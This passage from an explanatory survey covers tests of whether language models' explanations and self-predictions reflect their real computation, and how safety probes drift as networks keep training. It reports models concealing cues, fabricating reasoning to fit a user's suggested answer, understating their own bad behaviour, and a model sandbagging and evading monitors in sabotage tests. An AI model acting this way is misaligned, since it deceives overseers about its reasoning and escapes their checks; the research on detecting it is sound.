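The subtraction matters because the first three models already chose X about 22% of the time without the cue. On those questions the cue may have made no difference, so an explanation that leaves it out could be correct. But there are too few of these cases to explain why the models mentioned the cue so rarely. Qwen3 1.7B answered X about 90% of the time with the cue, so roughly a quarter of those answers might have been the same without it. It named the cue in 1.84% of the cases where it followed it. Even if all of those mentions were in the other three quarters, the rate there would be only about 2.4%.

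A tester should also separate the questions where the model followed the cue from those where it did not. Qwen3 8B named the expert in 3.1% of explanations when it had followed the cue and 16.7% when it had not, so most of its mentions came with answers that the cue did not change. On the questions where the model did not follow the cue, step 5 asks it to defend an answer it did not give, so those explanations do not describe a choice it made.

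Automatic counts of how often explanations mention a cue need to be checked by hand. Eftekharizadeh searched the explanations for a few phrases, read every hit, and then searched the rest with a much wider vocabulary. The first search had missed eight mentions among 8,464 explanations. It missed seven of them because the program limited each explanation to 48 tokens (short pieces of text), which cut these off just before "expert" or a similar word. Longer explanations might have named the cue more often.

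### Reasoning written before the answer

Eftekharizadeh's models answered immediately and explained themselves afterwards, so their explanations could not have caused their answers. Many current models write notes, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These notes can cause the answer because the model processes them again as it produces the answer.

A tester can check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially by task. Sometimes a tester can tell from the reasoning alone that the model didn't use a step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle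 as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 to add up the perimeter, so some other computation must have produced the 13.

A model's written reasoning can help cause its answer and still conceal where the answer came from. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot compute that cosine directly. With no help, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and a trace of its internal computation showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the trace, it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5 to find the cosine it needed. When the team suppressed the features for "4" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8.

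The model produced reasoning that led to whatever answer the team suggested as the user. Editing the 0.8 alone could have missed this, because the edit might well have changed the final answer and made the notes look like a true account of how the model reached it. When the problem instead involved the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, it always took the root of 64 to be 8, though it did some second-guessing when the suggested answer was wrong.

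Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithful reasoning:

- the steps matter to the conclusion;
- the conclusion depends on the steps;
- the steps include every critical cause;
- the steps are sound.

The cosine notes fail the third condition most clearly. Soundness is an odd requirement for a description, because a model that reasons badly and writes that reasoning down has described itself correctly. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't a strict condition, though they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

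### How often reasoning models name a cue

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the cue test to models that reason before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training rewarded models for using such cues, they used them more but still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

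Young then tested 12 downloadable reasoning models on 498 questions, asking each question once without a cue and once with each of six kinds of cue, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement of the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. The 25% figure for one model in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

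These rates depend heavily on how they are counted. Three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For cues that appealed to the user's or an authority's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. In Young's main count, these "sycophancy" cues are among the least acknowledged, at 53.9%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also covers 12 downloadable models, used a keyword count and found them the most openly acknowledged kind. A keyword search counts a mention of the professor who supplied the cue, even if the model doesn't admit that the professor's opinion settled its answer.

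The choice of hint also affects how often a model acknowledges it. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Barez and colleagues note Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. That is reasonable when a doctor is relying on an explanation, but it doesn't show that the exact percentages are accurate.

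The notes can be useful for some purposes without fully explaining what caused the answer. Companies use them for monitoring, in which a person or another model reads them for signs of misbehaviour. The evidence from OpenAI's newest widely released model, GPT-6 Astra, is discouraging for this use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model controls the content of its notes better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

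OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor, and that Astra violates security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company found no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking notes, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But even without an instruction to evade, telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its notes disproportionately, according to the model's system card (a technical report on its testing), as quoted by Gizmodo. A tester should therefore run the cue test both with and without telling the model about a monitor, since a good rate in one condition may not carry over to the other.

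Astra's notes may also be incomplete for the more basic reason that the model reportedly does part of its reasoning through "recurrent depth", which repeats internal processing without writing the intermediate steps in natural language (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of the technique. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

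### Why silence does not show a lack of access

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that an explanation is another run of the model. If that run has no access to how the model produced its answer, the explanation cannot reflect it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain.

The conclusion follows only if the information is unavailable. When a language model writes an explanation, its attention heads read activations from the earlier text, including the point where it gave its answer. In Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", changing those earlier activations changed whether the model claimed to have meant the word. A later run can therefore draw on traces of an earlier one. A tester has to find out whether it does so for a particular explanation.

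When an explanation omits a cue, the omission doesn't show whether the computation that wrote the explanation used the cue. That computation may never use the cue, or it may use the cue to choose its words without naming it, and the two cases can produce identical text. Models can also leave out things they have just written. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, hint-related keywords appeared in the model's notes but not in its answer. In 11.8%, they appeared in neither.

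Naming the cue is also weak evidence that a model has access to the real cause of its answer. The sentence about the expert is in the prompt, so any reader can guess that it influenced the answer. A model could infer this from the prompt too, and its explanation would be true but not based on access to the cause.

### From present to causally used

A tester has to look inside the network to find out whether the explanation draws on the cue. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four findings that researchers easily confuse: the information can be present in the activations, attributed to a few components, perturbable (meaning that intervening changes the explanation), or causally used. None of the first three findings establishes that the information is causally used.

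| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A fitted direction in the activations recovers which option the cue named | The model stores the words of the prompt but does not use them here | Edit the direction and see whether the explanation changes |
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for any fluent text | Other components of the same kind and layer |
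| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| Editing the fitted direction changes the explanation | Any similar edit would change it | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

The activations clearly contained information about the cue. On new questions, the fitted directions accounted for 94–97% of the variation in how the activations differed between cues. This figure was almost the same in Llama 3.2 1B as in the 3B model, even though the cue affected the smaller model's answers less than half as much. How well a tester can read a cue from the activations is evidently a poor guide to how much the cue influences the answers.

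The evidence for the next two findings failed its controls. Eftekharizadeh had required the most important components in Qwen3 1.7B to matter twice as much as random ones. They mattered 2.42 times as much on one set of questions, but only 1.85 times as much on the set reserved for checking. Copying activations from the answering run moved the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale, but copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect occurred regardless of the cue.

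### The scrambled-label control

The most instructive result comes from Llama 3.2 3B and the last row of the table. The test worked like this:

1. On a set of training questions, record the activations at the point where the model gives its answer, once with a cue naming X and once with a cue naming another wrong option. Subtract one from the other.
2. From these differences, estimate the direction in which the activations move when the cue changes from one option to another, for example from A to C.
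3. On a new question, remove whatever part of the activations lies along that direction. Measure how far the probabilities for the explanation's first word move towards those that the other cue would produce.
4. Shuffle the option labels separately for each training question, estimate the directions again, and repeat the removal.

A score of 1 in step 3 would mean that the edit had as much effect as changing the cue in the prompt. The real direction scored only 0.0028, but the confidence interval excluded zero, and the score was reliably higher than for a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations. Many researchers would have stopped testing there and concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

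The directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that the upper confidence limit for this share must be below 50%, so the result failed that test. Most of the effect did not depend on information about which option the cue had named.

The control may make the test too strict, because a scrambled direction is still a mixture of the differences recorded in step 1 and may partly overlap with the real direction. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling also changes which pairs of options the estimate compares, and calls the control a stress test rather than a way to cleanly isolate the cue's identity.

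A fair comparison also needs edits of similar size, and removing the activations along two directions of equal length can change them by different amounts. If the activations are two numbers, 3 and 4, removing the part along the first axis takes away 3, while removing the part along the second takes away 4. For Llama 3.2 3B, the real and scrambled edits were about equally large. Llama 3.2 1B passed a variant of the test that replaced the activations along the direction instead of removing them. In that variant, however, the real edit was about 3 times as large as the scrambled one and 12 times as large as the random one, and this difference alone could explain why the model passed.

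These results do not show that the explanations lack access to the cue. The edits changed one direction at one position and left the expert's sentence in the prompt, where the model could read it again while explaining. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so even a clean pass would not have shown whether the explanation was using the cue or that agreement. Eftekharizadeh judges causal access "not established", and only for the pathways tested.

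## Testing whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when it would give up a correct answer because a user insisted on a wrong one. It predicts that it would do so more often in law than in arithmetic, and a test confirms this. The chatbot may still have based the prediction on what it learned about AI assistants in general. Its training text includes discussion of their habit of giving in to users, so another chatbot could have made the same prediction.

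The tester therefore needs to compare the model's predictions about itself with an observer's. Privileged access is information about a system that the system can use and an outside observer cannot. If an equally well-informed observer predicts the model as accurately as the model predicts itself, the model's accuracy is no evidence of privileged access. A model that does better than the observer may have such access, but only if the comparison was fair. An observer who has read one conversation is much easier to beat than one trained on thousands of the model's answers.

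### What counts as privileged access

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan propose an undemanding, "lightweight" definition of introspection. A model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random as it rises. A model that writes a sentence, finds it odd and correctly infers that its temperature is high would be introspecting under this definition.

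*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The fever caused the reading, and the person can report it correctly, but so can anyone else in the room. Song and colleagues require introspection to be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. A model would meet this condition if it could use little computation to report something that an outsider could find only with a computationally intensive probe.

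They tested four OpenAI and Google models on the temperature question. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that read the same sentences. The test is hard, though, because sampling happens after the network has computed its scores for the next word, so the network may have no trace of the setting except the words already sampled.

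*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) requires that the model can recover the information because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so. Its definition does not consider how much computation either one uses. In the paper's test, a model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score after each. A probe computed the score from the model's activations, and nothing in the text showed what would raise it. Four models showed only small and inconsistent control over the score. The test is stricter than asking a model to report a state, because the model also has to change that state.

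Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because a model uses its internal states for every task, including judging whether a film review is positive.

### Two models predicting one

The usual test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. It works as follows:

1. Give Llama 3.1 70B many short tasks, such as continuing a list of animals, and record a property of each answer, such as its second character.
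2. Fine-tune Llama to predict these properties from the task alone, without writing the answer first.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour.
4. Test both models on kinds of task that were not in the training.
5. Repeat the procedure with the roles reversed.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
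| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the result cannot be due to one model being a better predictor overall. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers on other tasks, but the new training included no questions about its own behaviour. On tasks where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the predictions are at least partly grounded, since they changed along with the behaviour.

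Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would answer and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common result when they predicted properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The models' advantage in predicting themselves was also missing for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to users. Llama predicted its own sycophantic behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

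Self-simulation is hard to reconcile with the condition on computation. An observer who is allowed to run Llama can give it the task and look at the second character, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama the question. Binder's definition avoids this problem by giving the observer only the model's training data. Which definition is better depends on whether the person asking the question could run the model on the task instead.

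### A model resembles itself most

Two models from the same family tend to predict each other better than two unrelated models do. A model may predict itself well for the same reason, since no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore tests whether models predict themselves better than this similarity would explain.

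The study tested 21 downloadable models on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. The difference between the log probabilities a model gives the two sentences measures its actual preference. Its answer to a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" gives its stated preference. The study then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's actual preferences, including its own.

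Some of the models differed only in their random starting weights. Within these pairs, a model's stated preferences predicted the other model's actual preferences about as well as its own, and a second experiment on predicting words gave the same result. This is a much stricter comparison than Binder's, but nobody had trained these models to report on themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found a self-advantage without such training (p = 0.021) in models estimating their own distributions of answers. Its observers were the other models in the study, so similarity could also explain that result.

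Lindsey thinks the evidence shows that models predict themselves better than an observer does, because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but not that they are explicitly aware of how they process anything.

### Explaining activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the same comparison to a network's internals. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the right answers, then fine-tuned models on three tasks:

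- **Feature descriptions:** given a direction in the activations, describe the kind of text that activates it.
- **Activation patching:** predict how the output changes when activations from another sentence replace the original ones.
- **Input ablation:** predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question changes when a hint is removed.

Qwen3 8B predicted the exact outcome of patching its own activations 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same target. For input ablation, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on ablation.

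For feature descriptions, the target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the explainers included closely related models. The first column of scores shows how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions of new features, and the second shows how well they predicted where a complete set of activations would respond. Both are out of 100.

| Explainer | Single features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
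| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target beats the unrelated Qwen and the much larger Llama, but Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, does just as well. The last two rows suggest that this is because the explainer receives the target's activations directly, and an explainer with a different internal format has to learn to translate them. Teaching the 70B model part of this translation beforehand recovered much of the lost performance. Li and colleagues also think that similar activations predict good explanations. In this task, a whole family of models therefore seems to share what they call privileged access.

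This explanation works less well for input ablation, where the explainer reads only text. The 25-point gap is the paper's strongest result, although it comes from a comparison with one unrelated model.

Other work on similar tasks gives less support to privileged access. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for models trained on their own behaviour. One pair of models showed an advantage on one task, but a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. The models' predictions also improved on prompts from a source not used in training, but Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that privileged access explains this.

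### Simulatability gain

Users usually want an explanation rather than a prediction, and an explanation can be tested by what it lets somebody else predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show a second language model, the predictor, one question and the first model's answer to it. The predictor then forecasts the first model's answer to a similar question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The improvement is the simulatability gain:

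simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time cannot gain more than 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible improvement:

normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

A normalised gain of 1 means the explanation allows perfect prediction, and a negative value means it makes predictions less accurate. Suppose our invented loan-screening model rejects an applicant, and a predictor forecasts the model's decisions on 100 similar applications.

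| What the predictor sees | Correct forecasts | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first application and decision | 70 | | |
| The same, with another model's explanation | 78 | 8 points | 8/30 = 26.7% |
| The same, with the model's own explanation | 79 | 9 points | 9/30 = 30% |

The explanation is useful because it corrects nine of the 30 mistakes. But another model's explanation corrects eight, so only one forecast in 100 is evidence that the loan model has information about itself that the other model lacks.

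Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly from tables of real data about patients, employees and bank customers. The questions in each pair usually differed in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure. The models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

The test for privileged access replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer to the first question.

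| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and none of the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. The models had not been trained to report on themselves. Reasoning models might have gained from seeing their own notes, but the Gemma models write no such notes and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. The other model's explanation still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The design also excludes comparisons within the same family, so it doesn't test whether a very similar model would have explained the decisions equally well.

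The averages also obscure some bad failures, since 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong forecast. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

### Predicting behaviour across many situations

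*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result. It measures how often models behave in certain ways under different conditions, using nine evaluations of behaviors including sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. The models then predicted their own rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations.

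| Information given | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 from a different model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35 from other models' answers about themselves |

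Information helped, but asking about the model itself worked about as well as asking the general question, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The 0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise in each. A fairer comparison correlates each model's answers with its own behaviour and with the other models' behaviour. Those correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, a self-advantage of 0.02.

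Models did give more favorable answers about themselves than about a generic agent. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points below the rate they predicted for a generic agent. The difference was 9 points when they were given the exact questions. Their predictions for themselves were also well below the measured rates. On a test of knowledge, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves than for a generic agent.

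This bias makes the 0.04 correlation harder to interpret. On some evaluations the models denied nearly all bad behaviour, and a model that always gives the same answer scores zero however much information it has. The correlation rose to 0.22 when Blandfort and Pawar instead asked which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, which the model could answer without stating an incriminating rate. They acknowledge that their tests cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

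### How much there was to predict

A low correlation might also mean that the measured rates were too noisy to predict. If a model's true rate of giving in is 30%, a sample of 20 questions will typically miss it by about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach. They used the measured rates and sample sizes to simulate pairs of repeat measurements, then correlated the first measurements with the second. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation (0.8 if the repeats correlate at 0.64), because both repeats contain noise but a perfect prediction has none. They left out cases where the repeats correlated below 0.5. The predictions based on exact questions typically reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noise does not explain the poor results.

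A behaviour can also be measurable and still leave a model little to report about itself. If every model struggles with the same subjects, a forecast from the other models' results will be nearly perfect. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the measurable variation that is specific to one model as:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *c* is the noise ceiling and *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. If *c* is 0.90 and *r* is 0.88, the share is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If *r* is 0.20 with the same ceiling, the share is 0.95.

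The real shares ranged from about 0.04 for the test of knowledge to about 0.97 for evaluations in which a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent and a user presses it to break the rules. A failure to find self-knowledge therefore means little in the test of knowledge and much more in the airline evaluations. In the airline evaluations, models given the exact questions scored 0.11 and 0.22 about themselves, and −0.09 and 0.02 about agents in general. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the average of other models' answers scored 0.24 and 0.21, and each correlation rests on only seven conditions. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they may have failed because long conversations are hard to forecast. The share is also an upper limit, since a model may be unable to report some of what is specific to it.

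### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in what the models had to predict. A network can work out a one-word answer in a single run, so the information is already inside it when the question arrives. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run contains a rate across many situations. This fits Binder's successes with short answers and failures with long ones, but it doesn't explain why Qwen had a large advantage in predicting the effect of a hint while Llama had none in predicting its own sycophancy.

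Training also affects how well models predict themselves. Before fine-tuning, Binder's models predicted themselves about as well as a constant guess, and Li's did very badly. The two studies therefore show what models can learn to report, but most users ask models that have not had this training. Training may not make broader self-predictions accurate, since Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its own record also changed the behaviour it was meant to predict.

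The choice of observer is the biggest weakness in the positive results. A model's advantage in predicting itself is large when the observer is an unrelated model, but it disappeared when Li used an older Llama as the observer and when Song used near-twins. A better test would apply Binder's training to two models that differ only in their random starting weights, then have both predict one of them. If the target still predicted itself better, similarity would be a much less convincing explanation.

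So far, the best evidence for privileged access comes from short answers, which an engineer could get by running the model. Self-prediction would save far more work on long tasks that are expensive to rehearse, but the evidence for it there is weak. When direct measurement is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a closely similar model or asking the model about AI agents in general, which in their tests was about as accurate as asking it about itself and less biased.

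## Keeping a self-model current while the network goes on training

Every test so far gives a result for one version of a system. Companies often keep training a network after testing it, and a description that was accurate before the training may be wrong afterwards.

When a fixed component describes a network that is still being trained, the mismatch between the two tends to grow, which is called drift. This affects the probes that engineers use as monitors, for example to raise an alarm when the activations indicate a harmful request. Such a probe is a small self-model because it is part of the running system and describes that system's state.

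### How a rotation breaks a frozen probe

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 for long requests and −1 for short ones. A probe classifies a request as harmful whenever the first activation is positive, so it is always right. Further training then rotates the representation by a quarter turn, so each pair (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

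| Request | Activations before | Activations after | Frozen probe's answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | Harmless (wrong) |
| Harmful, short | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | Harmful |
| Harmless, long | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Harmless |
| Harmless, short | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | Harmful (wrong) |

The probe is now right only half the time, because it now detects short requests. But the network has lost no information, since the second number now separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Its answers need not change either, because training can adjust the next layer's weights to match. A plot of all the activations would also look the same, with the same four points.

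One repair, called realignment, is to run the same requests through the old and new versions of the network and find the rule that turns each new pair of activations back into the old one. Here, the rule is (a, b) → (b, −a). The engineers apply it to the new activations and keep the old probe. Realignment needs no labels because the engineers only have to know that both pairs came from the same request. The alternative, refitting, is to train a new probe on labelled examples.

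Neither repair would work if training had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. If the first number became 0 for every request and the second stayed as it was, long harmful requests and long harmless ones would both be (0, 1), and no probe could separate them. A frozen probe's accuracy can fall in either case, so the fall alone doesn't show whether the probe is out of date or the information is gone.

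### How quickly probes fail

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured drift in small language models trained on synthetic stories, where the facts of each story were known exactly. Probes for those facts fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the activations, restored the probes' accuracy after being fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations. The activations therefore still encoded the facts, but in a form the original probes could not decode. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so real drift is more complex than the quarter turn above.

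The result is less clear in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), which followed a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, through training that rewarded it for writing correct code. Each test prompt assigned tasks to several names, added distracting text, and asked for one name's task. Probes were used to read the right task from the model's activations. The accuracy of a probe that was fitted before the code training and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe that was refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

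Refitting recovered 0.078 and left 0.072 unrecovered. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their comparison doesn't support counting the first amount as misreading and the second as lost information. A linear probe can also fail because the network has started to store the information in a form that such a probe cannot read. Elsewhere, the paper reports no detectable trend for a refitted probe during the same training and doesn't reconcile the two results, so it is uncertain whether the refitted probe got worse, though the frozen one clearly did.

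*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest measurements. Duan trained probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then kept the probes frozen while applying twelve kinds of update to the models. Quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about one case in seven it lowered the probe's AUROC to below 0.70.

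These percentages come from 2,520 cases, but many differ only in the layer or the examples used to train the probe, so the evidence is weaker than that count implies. In a subset of 42 cases, refitting the probe typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that the network still held the information and the old probe was misreading it.

The damage also depended on what the probe was for. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-data probes had a large drop, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. Fine-tuning aimed at privacy damaged the personal-data probes most, but fine-tuning aimed at safety left the refusal probes mostly intact. An update's purpose therefore doesn't reliably predict which probes it will damage.

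### Dictionaries of features

A probe reads one thing. To describe an activation more fully, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features. Its first half gives each feature a strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. Its second half multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the sum of two terms:

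loss = (size of the reconstruction error)² + α × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term, weighted by α, keeps most strengths at zero. People or language models then name each feature after the texts that activate it. These names describe the network as it was when the dictionary was trained.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied a frozen dictionary to a small Gemma model during fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between old and new activations stayed at 0.96 or above, but the similarity between old and new feature strengths fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer after training on logical inference. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16°, which means an activation of unchanged length has moved by more than a quarter of that length. A feature also switches off completely when its strength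 falls below a threshold, so a modest movement can change which features are active. The drop in feature similarity shows that the old dictionary now gives a different description, but it doesn't measure how much the network's processing has changed.

A simplified dictionary with one direction and no threshold shows which changes make a dictionary outdated. Suppose the activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. The best single direction is the first axis, which leaves an average squared error of 1. If training rotates the representation by 30°, the frozen dictionary's error becomes 9 × sin² 30° + 1 × cos² 30° = 3. A new dictionary would still have an error of 1, so keeping the old one adds 2. If training had instead doubled both variances without a rotation, replacing the dictionary would not help, because the error would be 2 with either one.

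In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) use this kind of analysis to interpret an experiment on successive generations of a model, each trained entirely on text written by the one before. A parallel line of models received the same amount of training on real text. Over five generations, dictionaries from the original model fitted the models trained on generated text progressively worse than the models trained on real text. In Gemma 2 2B, an early layer was hardly affected, but a late layer was badly affected.

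The comparison isolates the effect of training on a model's own output, but it subtracts any ageing of the dictionary that ordinary training causes. It therefore provides little evidence about how long a dictionary lasts when a company trains on real text. Each line was also trained only once.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Gupte and colleagues then trained the old dictionaries further on each new generation. This removed most of the extra reconstruction error, but in the smaller model, Pythia 160M, the individual features did not fully recover. Classifiers limited to the one, two or five most relevant features still did worse than in the real-text line. Classifiers that could use every feature did about as well as in that line, so the information was present but spread over more features.

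The two-number layer shows how this can happen. Start with the activations before the quarter turn and a dictionary with one feature for harm and one for length. Turning both directions by 45° gives two new features that still reconstruct every activation exactly. However, the first one now equals (harm + length)/√2:

| Request | Old first feature | New first feature |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | 1 | 1.41 |
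| Harmful, short | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, long | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless, short | −1 | −1.41 |

An engineer who keeps the label "harmful" on this feature will not be able to use it to tell a short harmful request from a long harmless one. The reconstruction error does not reveal the problem, because it is zero both times.

This shows only that features can lose their meaning during adaptation. In a real sparse autoencoder, the penalty on feature strengths limits how freely the directions can turn. In Gemma, classifiers that used few features largely recovered after the dictionary was adapted, and two tests that removed selected features gave mixed results.

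### When to retest and how to repair

The evidence supports a procedure that starts before the update:

1. Keep the old checkpoint, a fixed set of unlabelled prompts, and a labelled test set that plays no part in any repair.
2. After any fine-tuning, score the frozen probe on the labelled test set. After quantization, check a sample of probes.
3. If a probe has got worse, realign it with the unlabelled prompts and score it again.
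4. If realignment isn't enough, refit the probe with labelled examples.
5. If the refitted probe also fails, try other layers and more flexible probes. If those fail too, the options are to give up the monitor or retrain the network so that it stores the information in a readable form.

The score should include the detection rate at the false-alarm rate the engineers use. For Duan's harmfulness probes, the median loss of AUROC over all updates was only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate typically fell by 10 percentage points.

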